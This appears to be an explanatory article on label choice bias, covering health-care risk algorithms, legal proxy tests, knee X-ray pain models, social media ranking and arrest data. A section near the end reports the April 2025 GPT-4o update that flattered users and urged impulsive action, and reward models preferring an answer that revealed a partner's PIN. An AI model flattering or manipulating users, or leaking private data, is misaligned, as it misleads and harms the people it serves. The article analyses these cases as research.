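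The other test found no bias. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) used Medicare records to check two of the cost-predicting models that the actuarial firm Milliman sells. They compared 135,247 Black patients with an equal number of White patients of similar ages, using scores from 2016 data and chronic conditions from 2017. In the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients averaged 21.5 conditions and White patients 21.7. The firm counted many more kinds of condition than the 2019 study did. When Rode and Leida drew 10,000 random samples from these data, the gap never exceeded 5%.

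Rode and Leida think that their models avoided the bias partly because past costs were not among the inputs. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Singh and Ramamurthy also left out past costs and still found a gap. Spending per illness may be another reason. In Milliman's sample, average monthly spending divided by the average number of conditions is about $98 for White patients and $104 for Black patients. The same calculation with annual spending at the hospital in the 2019 study gives about $6,280 for White patients and $4,440 for Black patients. These ratios are crude, and they can be compared only within each study because the two studies used different lists of conditions. But they fit the algebra in the previous section, in which a cost label puts a group at a disadvantage only if that group receives less spending per illness.

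Milliman was testing its own product, and its data had no laboratory results to show how severe people's conditions were. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that the test could not detect bias from illnesses doctors had never recorded. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that every cost-predicting algorithm has a bias as large as Optum's. A hospital would have to check the algorithm on its own patients.

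### Benjamin's criticism

The same issue of *Science* carried a commentary, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, by Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton University. Benjamin praised the study for showing how a seemingly harmless choice of label could have life-threatening results, but objected to its account of why Black patients cost less. The researchers had written that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system reduced their use of care, and had mentioned lack of trust as a possible reason. Benjamin blamed racism, both in institutions and between individuals. She thought it more accurate to say of Black patients that "they are valued less" than that they cost less, and argued that the real problem was that medicine had not been trustworthy.

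Benjamin illustrated the danger with Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951, when its wards were segregated, and later died. Benjamin imagined the hospital using a cost-predicting algorithm instead of open segregation. Because hospitals had spent little on Black patients, the algorithm would underestimate the care Lacks needed, and staff would send her home with the same fatal result, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

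Benjamin also argued that if institutions valued Black people more, they would not spend less on their care, and the original algorithm might work equally well for everyone. The algebra supports this argument. Changing the label can give more Black patients a place in the programme, but it does not change how much hospitals spend on Black patients' illnesses, so a Black patient outside the programme may still receive less care than an equally sick White patient. Benjamin therefore wanted developers to go beyond scoring individual patients and build tools that assess how institutions put people at risk, so that the public could hold those institutions accountable.

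## How can an organisation find and replace a mismatched target?

Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to one algorithm for their 2019 study. Their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* turns the study's method into a procedure that hospitals, insurers and other organisations can follow themselves. The organisation lists every algorithm it uses, tests each one against its ideal target, retrains or stops using those that fail, and keeps checking the rest.

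### Listing the algorithms and their targets

Few organisations keep a central list of their algorithms. For Obermeyer and colleagues, any number given to a decision-maker to inform a decision counts as an algorithm, so the list should include simple point scores as well as machine learning. Staff may not think of such scores as algorithms, which is why the playbook suggests open-ended interviews and a search of the health records for words like "score" and "risk". One senior executive, the "steward", takes responsibility for the list, with advice from a committee that includes people from outside the organisation.

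The next step is to write down each algorithm's actual and ideal targets. The actual target can be hard to find out. In the playbook's example, a team leader calls a tool a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, answers that it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material states that the variable is next year's medical spending. To find the ideal target, the steward asks what decision the score informs. This team uses the score to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people whose health is likely to get worse, so the ideal target is a need for care that extra help can meet.

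Obermeyer and colleagues give several other examples of mismatches from their work with large organisations:

| Use | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the gap may differ between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where patients go after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
| Scheduling clinic appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to attending |
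| Targeting preventive care | A new disease | A billing record with the disease's code | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |

They rate the risk of bias as high in all three. The rating is only a hypothesis at this stage, but it helps the organisation decide what to test first.

### The diagnostic graph

The main test is a graph. It requires each person's score and group, and some measure of the ideal target.

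1. Rank people by score and divide them into bins, such as tenths or hundredths. These go along the horizontal axis.
2. Within each bin, work out the average of the ideal target for each group, and plot it on the vertical axis.
3. Draw one line per group, with error bars to show the uncertainty in each average.

If the lines coincide, people with the same score have the same average need, regardless of group. If one line is higher, people in that group have to be sicker to get the same score. In the earlier example of ten candidates for a support programme, a score of $6,000 would correspond to 6 illnesses on group A's line and 8 on group B's. The gap matters most near the cut-off, because a gap among people with very low scores may not change anyone's treatment.

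Unrepresentative training data can also cause a gap, so a gap alone does not prove that the label is at fault. To distinguish the two causes, the analyst redraws the graph with the actual target on the vertical axis. If the lines nearly coincide for spending but not for illness, as in the 2019 study, the label is the problem. If the lines are apart on both graphs, a new label may not be enough.

An outsider can draw the graph without seeing how the model works. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, an article by members of the playbook team, recommends this kind of test to regulators partly because it does not expose trade secrets. Data on race is often harder to get. If an organisation has none, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames and addresses, which is more reliable for group averages than for individuals.

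### Testing the gap at the threshold

When the lines are hard to tell apart by eye, the analyst can compare the groups' average need among the people whom the algorithm would select, such as the top 2%. Suppose these people include 400 from group A, with an average of 4.0 chronic conditions, and 100 from group B, with an average of 4.6. If the standard deviation is 2 in both groups, the standard error of the difference is:

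√(2²/400 + 2²/100) ≈ 0.22

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is then about 0.2 to 1.0 conditions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 25 people from group B, the standard error would be 0.41 and the interval would run from −0.2 to 1.4. A small hospital could therefore easily miss a serious bias, and a non-significant result does not prove that its algorithm is fair.

The comparison can also mislead when the groups' scores are distributed differently within the top 2%. If more of group B's members in that range are near the very top, group B's members there will be sicker on average even if the two lines on the graph coincide. Comparing only people just above the cut-off largely avoids this.

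### Why one measure is not enough

No single variable measures health, so Obermeyer and colleagues advise drawing the graph several times with different measures on the vertical axis. The 2019 study did this with chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory tests.

Agreement between measures is most convincing when their weaknesses differ. A blood test depends much less on doctors' judgement than a count of diagnoses does, so if both show a gap between groups, the gap is hard to attribute to how doctors diagnose. But all of these measures leave out people who never see a doctor, and adding more measures from the same records will not fix that.

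### A worked case in emergency triage

The right test also depends on the decision. Nearly every emergency department in the United States sorts arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a set of rules that gives each patient one of five levels. A nurse first picks out the patients who look critically ill or at high risk. The nurse then predicts how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, each remaining patient will use, and generally gives higher priority to those expected to use more.

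The ideal target is a condition that needs immediate attention. Expected use of resources is a plausible proxy because sicker people tend to need more tests, but equally sick patients receive different amounts of care depending on their race and insurance. Suppose an insured patient and an uninsured patient arrive with the same early signs of a dangerous infection, and the department usually runs fewer tests on uninsured people. A nurse who correctly predicts fewer tests for the uninsured patient may give that patient a lower priority.

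Triage decides who gets a rapid first assessment, which uses few resources. If the patient turns out to be fine, the medical team moves on to someone else, whereas a missed emergency can be fatal. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore focus mainly on the true positive rate in each group, the share of critical conditions that triage catches. Care management places, by contrast, are scarce, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from a patient who does.

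Suppose 500 patients from each of two groups, A and B, arrive in a month, and 20 in each group have a critical condition. The department rapidly assesses 60 patients from each group and catches 18 of the critical cases in group A but only 14 in group B, so the true positive rates are 90% and 70%. If it assessed 80 from each group instead, it might catch 19 in group A and 18 in group B. It would then catch 5 more emergencies and have 35 more false alarms. That is eight extra assessments for each extra emergency caught, which is probably worthwhile. A better target could catch more emergencies without the extra assessments.

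To measure the ideal target at a large academic medical centre, the playbook team asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory studies and outcomes that they could find in the records. By this measure, the existing index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. The playbook gives no figures for the gap. The true gap may be larger than the team measured, because undiagnosed conditions may be missing from the records. In 2021 the team was still preparing to replace the index.

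### Retraining, new data or suspension

When an algorithm fails the test, Obermeyer and colleagues first try retraining it on the measure that revealed the bias. This is often practical because the organisation already has the data, as the hospital in the 2019 study did. The analyst then redraws the graph with the new scores. This check should also use measures other than the new label, because a model trained on diagnoses will tend to look fair when it is judged by diagnoses.

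If the records contain no suitable label, the organisation can buy other data or collect its own. One of the team's partners, for example, planned to send blood-sugar tests for home use to patients who had never been tested. If that fails, the organisation can abandon the algorithm or suspend it while looking for a replacement. Whether suspension helps depends on what staff would do instead. Brookings warns that human decisions can also be biased, and that bias may be easier to fix in an algorithm than in a person.

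Obermeyer and colleagues say that retrained algorithms "just work better, for everyone". This claim is too strong when the number of places is fixed, because every patient who gains a place displaces another. With a better label, the places can still go to sicker people.

A model's performance can change after a successful test, for example when a hospital buys new imaging equipment or starts using the model on children instead of adults. The playbook recommends a written schedule for repeat audits and a safe way for staff to report concerns. It also recommends that organisations document how well each algorithm predicts both its actual and its ideal target.

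### What buyers of commercial models can do

A hospital that buys a model can usually test it but not retrain it. The vendor may refuse to share the training data or offer only one label. The hospital can still draw the diagnostic graph for its own patients and show the vendor the result. It can also add a second model that ranks patients with similar scores by predicted illness, or buy a different product.

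American hospitals are about to lose one source of information about these products. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, including its intended use, training data and performance. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to a nutrition label. In October 2026 the federal health technology office finalised a rule that abolishes the cards. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors.

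The office's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the change. Some commenters on the proposal replied that the cards were for the staff who buy and oversee the software. This point is more relevant to label choice bias, because a purchasing committee can do more about a model's target than a nurse can. A committee that wants the cards' information will now have to ask for it in the contract, along with the name of the variable the model predicts.

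### Proxies in discrimination law

American courts dealt with mismatched proxies long before machine learning. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court considered Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. These limits would have excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state defended them as a proxy for strength but offered no evidence of the connection, and the Court ruled against the limits. It pointed out that an employer who needs strong guards could test their strength directly, though it did not ban proxies in general. Replacing a label with one closer to the ideal target follows the same logic.

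Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, developed a statistical version of this reasoning called the input accountability test. For the prison case, the analyst would fit the equation:

height = a + b × strength + e

Here, e is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain. If e is lower on average for women, women are shorter on average than equally strong men, and a height requirement will exclude some women who are strong enough for the job. Height then fails the test, even if it is closely related to strength overall. Bartlett and colleagues designed the test for a model's inputs, but the same calculation can be applied to a label.

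Obermeyer and colleagues describe their graph as very similar to Bartlett's input accountability test. But the two can disagree, because the test compares the proxy among people with equal strength, while the graph compares need among people with equal scores. Suppose a score measures need with the same random error in both groups, but high need is rarer in group A. A larger share of group A's high scorers will then have high scores because of random error. Their average need will therefore be lower, and the graph will show a gap even though the score passes the test.

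### The American rule on health-care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists screening, risk prediction, diagnosis and treatment planning among the tools' uses. Hospitals, doctors and insurers that use the tools must, among other things, make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination.

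The duty to look for risky tools covers only tools whose inputs measure a protected trait. The algorithm in the 2019 study would have qualified because its inputs included age and sex. But a model without such inputs can also have a mismatched target, and the regulation does not specifically require a hospital to look for such models. Many other health-care tools fall outside the definition, as the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out.

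The provision on decision tools remains in force in 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The government's notice of the ruling (Federal Register, 2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among those affected and confirms that the rest of the regulation still applies.

Enforcement is much less certain. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but even then the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described HHS's intentions as unclear. In July 2026, HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.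 LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal the provision on decision tools. But organisations rarely choose a biased label on purpose, and federal policy is now to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible. HHS therefore seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended mismatch.

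A change of label is less open than a quota to HHS's objection that rules based on effects encourage organisations to balance their numbers by race. The retrained models in the 2019 study did not use race as an input, and the one trained on chronic conditions ranked patients by predicted illness. The researchers needed data on race only to find the problem and measure the improvement.

### Whether insurers and vendors have changed their labels

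Some insurers were working on the problem by 2021. The playbook thanks Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina and Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, among others, for helping with its research, but it does not link them to particular algorithms or name any insurer that put a new label into use. Optum, a vendor, helped test a combined label on past records, but this does not show that it released a new product.

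The playbook team's general claims about retrained algorithms rest largely on private work with such partners, which outsiders cannot easily check. Brookings discloses that Obermeyer has also received speaking or consulting fees from several health-care companies, including the insurers Anthem and Independence Blue Cross. The 2019 experiments are stronger evidence because their published results show how each measure changed when the label changed.

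## Does changing the target help in X-ray reading, content ranking and language models?

The 2019 study replaced one label from hospital records with another. In other fields, the better label may be a patient's own account of pain or a user's answer to a survey question. Researchers have tried such labels on knee X-rays and social media posts. With language models, however, one company made its chatbot worse by adding a label that people had supplied directly.

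### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Knee osteoarthritis is a painful, gradual degeneration of the joint. Radiologists judge its severity from X-rays, often using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, a 0-to-4 grading system developed decades ago in White British populations. In the United States, Black patients report considerably more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain may come from factors outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, or from damage in the knee that the scale misses. The cause matters for treatment because knee replacement can address joint damage but not stress.

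In 2021, a team including two researchers from the 2019 health-care study tested the second explanation by changing the target. Earlier software had learned to reproduce radiologists' grades, but this team trained a neural network to predict from X-ray images how much pain the patient reported. The pain score came from a questionnaire about everyday movements, such as fully straightening the knee.

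The data covered 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it, and gave 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The network learned from 2,877 of these people. The researchers tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. To find out how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity accounts for, they fitted the equation:

pain = a + b × Black + c × severity

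Here, "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, nearly all of whom were White. The number b is the gap in pain that remains between Black patients and others with the same knee severity score on the chosen measure. The researchers estimated the same kind of gap for patients with incomes below $50,000 and for those without a college degree.

| Measure of severity | Racial gap remaining (points out of 100) | Share of racial gap explained | Share of income gap explained | Share of education gap explained |
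|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – | – | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's predicted pain | 6.1 | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the racial gap are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison changes two things at once, replacing the radiologist with a network and the grade with pain. But the team also trained a network of the same design on the radiologists' grades, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in those grades. That network would therefore probably explain about as little of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, although the team did not report that figure.

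The new label also worked better with diverse training data. When the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

### Whether reported pain is a sound target

Relieving pain is a major goal of knee treatment, so a patient's report of pain is close to the ideal target. The report also doesn't depend on a doctor's impression, which could carry racial and class bias into the model. Earlier research had found both biases in how observers judge other people's pain.

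If the aim is to measure damage inside the knee, though, reported pain is only a proxy. Stress can make the same damage hurt more, and one group may live with more stress than another. As with the other flawed labels, this error biases the scores if the inputs can predict it. An X-ray does not show stress, but it might contain clues to a person's race or income. The network could then predict more pain for Black patients because they report more pain, and its predictions would seem to account for the racial gap without the network detecting any damage in their knees.

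The researchers tested for this by adjusting for race, income and education. Reported pain rose by 0.94 points for each point of predicted pain before the adjustment and by 0.83 points after it. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. These results show that the network picks up real signs of pain, but not that all of the 43% comes from such signs.

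The network trained without any Black patients is a stricter test, because it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times the 9% explained by radiologists' grades. Some of the drop from 43% may be due to kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients and were missing from this network's training data. A fifth is therefore a cautious estimate of how much of the gap comes from the knee itself.

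Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network accounts for 16% of the variation in pain scores and the grade for 10%, and nobody knows which features of the image the network relies on.

The team also simulated who might qualify for knee replacement if surgeons required both severe pain and a severe X-ray. Replacing the grade with the network's measure, while counting the same number of knees as severe, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper, treats the study as a new kind of case because the researchers built the algorithm to remedy a disparity. The simulation used old records, as the 2019 study did, and can't show whether the extra patients would benefit from an operation.

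The better label already existed because the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a federally funded research project, had collected pain scores from its participants along with the X-rays. A hospital that stores only images and radiologists' reports would have to start asking its patients about their pain.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social media companies choose which posts to show by predicting engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking. The ideal target is arguably whether the user values the post. The two differ because people also reply to posts that make them angry. The resulting bias mainly favors some kinds of post over others, although it can also affect how groups of people see one another.

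Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the algorithm of Twitter, now called X, showed people tweets they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

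The researchers used these answers to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. The table compares both rankings with the newest-first timeline. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Ranking by engagement | Ranking by stated preference |
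|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Tweets hostile to a political opponent | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 |

Twitter's algorithm was little better than a newest-first timeline at showing people tweets they said they wanted, and it was worse for political tweets. Users said they did not want 22% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 16% of those in the newest-first timeline.

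Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and partisanship. The figure in the last row is large partly because the researchers ranked the tweets by the same answers they then used to judge the ranking. A real platform would have to predict users' answers for tweets they had never rated, and its predictions would often be wrong. The other figures in that column are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

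The stated-preference timeline was more one-sided, with the largest share of tweets from the user's own political side and the smallest share from the other side. Hostility fell almost entirely because people rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under the engagement ranking. How users felt about the other side after reading showed no statistically significant difference between the two rankings. People apparently want less hostility towards their own side but don't much mind it towards their opponents, so a label that accurately records their wishes will include that preference.

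Milli and colleagues then deducted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility towards political opponents. A hostile tweet that the user wanted still ranked above one the user felt indifferent about, so the penalty only broke ties between tweets the user rated equally. Attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political tweets, and users' satisfaction stayed the same. This mixed target did better than stated preference alone, but the researchers had to decide that hostility was bad.

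The comparison between engagement and newest-first followed a plan that the researchers had published in advance, but the re-ranking was exploratory. It also drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. That pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side, which users might have welcomed. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Because the study captured single moments, it could not show how people would change what they write if a platform stopped rewarding anger.

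Here the researchers had to collect the better label through surveys. Each survey took about half an hour and they paid $10 for it, which is affordable for a study but not for every post on a platform. Companies get some direct feedback from features such as "do not recommend" buttons, but users rarely press them.

### Inferring value from several signals

An earlier paper, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020), tried to get more information from those buttons. It treated value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise, and worked out how strongly each recorded behaviour indicates that V is 1. It applied this method to Twitter notifications, which users can open, reply to, share or dismiss with a button labelled "See less often".

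That button is the *anchor*, the one signal whose meaning the researchers assume they know. They assumed that nobody presses it for a notification they value:

P(V = 1 | button pressed) = 0

Every press then marks an unwanted notification. Most unwanted notifications get no press, but if the share that do is known, dividing the number of presses by that share gives the total. Suppose users open 10,000 notifications and press the button on 70 of them. If they press it on 2% of the opened notifications they don't value, then 70 / 0.02 = 3,500 were unwanted, and users valued the other 65%. The same calculation for notifications that users replied to or shared shows how strongly each behaviour indicates value. The model also handles combinations of behaviours, and its estimate of the probability that V is 1 becomes the new target.

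The pressing rate has to be right for each behaviour. People often open a notification to see what it is before they dismiss it, so the rate is higher among opened notifications. If the analyst in the example used a lower rate of 1%, they would infer 7,000 unwanted notifications from the 70 presses and take opening one as a sign of dislike.

Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem. They started from a 50% chance that a user values a notification. When their model ignored the connection between opening and pressing, a click on the notification lowered that chance to 32%. When they included the connection, a click raised it to 65%. In the final model, the chance was 84% if the user followed a link in the tweet and 93% if the user replied.

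These percentages depend on bold assumptions. To estimate the pressing rates, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this step a heuristic that needs care.

They fitted the model to three days of data on millions of users, but tested only whether its results made sense, such as whether a reply counted for more than a click. They did not compare its estimates with survey answers or report whether users were happier with the notifications it favoured. They list both checks among the ways to validate such a measure, along with a check for differences by the sex or race of an item's author.

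The anchor could also introduce bias between groups of users. Suppose one group presses the button for only 1% of the opened notifications it dislikes. Its 3,500 unwanted notifications would produce 35 presses, from which an analyst who assumed a rate of 2% would estimate only 1,750 unwanted notifications. The platform would then greatly overestimate this group's satisfaction.

Twitter had already recorded the button presses, so the method needed no new label. But checking its assumptions would require new data, such as a survey.

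### Human ratings in language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text. Developers then train these models further to give good answers. No dataset records which answers are good, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

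The ideal target is a good answer, and the rating is a proxy for it. The language model learns from a further proxy, the reward model's predictions of what raters would choose.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the errors in such ratings. They write the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t as:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

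The true label is μ_j. The other terms are errors that come from the item (β_j), from the person's lasting tendencies (ρ_i) and from passing causes such as tiredness (σ_ijt). Collecting more ratings averages out the passing errors, but not an error that most people make about the same item. If flattering answers mislead most raters, more raters will still prefer flattery. Collecting more ratings also doesn't remove a tendency that most of the raters share, which is a problem when they come from a narrow section of the public. Chew and colleagues also have a version of the model for subjective questions, such as whether a remark is hateful, in which the true label can differ from person to person.

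### Thumbs-up ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

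OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in a post on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

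The tests before release missed the problem because, as in the health-care case, they shared the weakness of the training signal. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The results were good, but people who enjoy flattery will rate flattering answers well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, yet the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. Its release process had no test for flattery.

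OpenAI's model got worse after this change of target, but the same update also changed other things, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI published no figures for the effect of the thumbs data alone. Going back to the previous version restored more balanced answers, but it reversed all the changes at once. The company's account therefore shows only that the thumbs data probably contributed.

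OpenAI already had reward signals that discouraged flattery better, but the update weakened their influence. It had no direct measure of flattery and had to add one to its release tests afterwards. OpenAI later reported significant progress in reducing flattery in GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update for conversations with people in distress, which the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. Expert judgement is a promising replacement for users' approval in such conversations, but OpenAI evaluated the update itself, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of expert judgement from the rest of the update.

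### Reward models and dialect

Ratings can also work less well for some groups of users than for others. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on the mainstream English associated with White Americans. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to translate them into African American Language. A reward model is accurate if it gives the better answer a higher score.

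All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a model correctly preferred a refusal when asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave the number away when the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. But the results were mixed when Mire and colleagues repeated this comparison on 2,365 pairs of texts translated by people, mostly from social media posts. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. The human-written texts had no prompts, so they were an unusual test for a reward model. The machine translations were also flawed. Students who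 speak the dialect had rated part of the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so odd spelling may explain some of the lower scores. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the lower scores, though it also rests on the machine translations.

The ratings themselves may not be to blame. The researchers assumed that the better answer in mainstream English remained better after translation, so the 4-point drop shows that the reward models were worse at predicting the existing label. They suggest that this is partly because the training data contain little African American Language. The problem would then be unrepresentative data, as in the first explanation for the pulse oximeter's errors, and more examples with the same kind of rating might fix it. If raters mark answers down because of the dialect, the label is biased too, but the study did not examine whether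 they do.

The ideal target is also debatable. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the same dialect. This looks like bias, but Mire and colleagues cite another study in which speakers of the dialect preferred a chatbot that used standard English to one that used their dialect, and trusted it more. A developer who rewarded matching the user's dialect without asking its speakers could choose another poor proxy.

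Mire and colleagues tested existing reward models and did not retrain any on different ratings, so their study cannot show whether a new rating target would help. To find out, a developer would first have to collect the new ratings. The researchers recommend gathering natural prompts and answers written by speakers of African American Language and giving those speakers a say in what counts as a good reply.

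## What can be done when the intended outcome is not recorded?

A hospital that doubts its label may be able to check it against blood tests, but nobody has a comparable record of who has committed a crime. Suppose the police arrest 20% of group A and 10% of group B within two years. Assume for simplicity that each offender commits one offence and that the police never arrest an innocent person. The arrest rate is then the share of people who offend multiplied by an offender's chance of arrest, so very different combinations of the two can produce the same arrest rate.

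| Explanation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offending, unequal detection | 40% × 50% = 20% | 40% × 25% = 10% |
| Unequal offending, equal detection | 40% × 50% = 20% | 20% × 50% = 10% |
| More offending in group B | 40% × 50% = 20% | 50% × 20% = 10% |

An algorithm that predicts arrests accurately will give group B half the average score of group A in all three cases, but this difference reflects the groups' offending only in the second case. More arrest records would not help distinguish the cases. An analyst has to use information from other sources, or work out how far the conclusions depend on assumptions that nobody can check.

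### Arrest as a measure of violent crime

Many American courts use risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Developers train the tools on rearrests. Drug arrests are a poor guide to who breaks drug laws, so researchers who check the tools for racial bias have increasingly relied on arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial mix of those arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys.

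*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. Victims of violence usually see their attacker, so the records often give the offender's race even when the police made no arrest.

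| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested a larger share of White offenders than of Black offenders for every offence. Most of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate produces a gap of 20 percentage points across the state. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

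The records do not show why arrest rates are low in these places. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some of the variation could also be an artefact of reporting, because a police force that doesn't report its unsolved cases will appear to solve nearly every case.

For a risk assessment tool, the bias in violent arrests would therefore tend to run in the opposite direction from the bias in drug arrests. A tool trained on data from both cities would underestimate reoffending by people in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. If a tool predicted arrests of any kind, the two biases would partly offset each other, and how much would depend on the local mix of crimes. Someone likely to commit another rape would also get a lower score than someone equally likely to commit another aggravated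 assault, because rape leads to an arrest less often.

### Testing whether a proxy fits its concept

According to Chew and colleagues' summary, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that many failures of fairness come from a mismatch between a concept, such as "risk" or "merit", and the proxy that represents it. To look for such mismatches, Jacobs and Wallach borrowed the social sciences' tests of *construct validity*, which is how well a measure captures the intended concept. The table applies five of these tests to arrest as a measure of violent offending.

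| Test | Question | Arrest for violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since police generally arrest people they suspect of a crime |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concept? | No, since only about one violent offence in five leads to an arrest |
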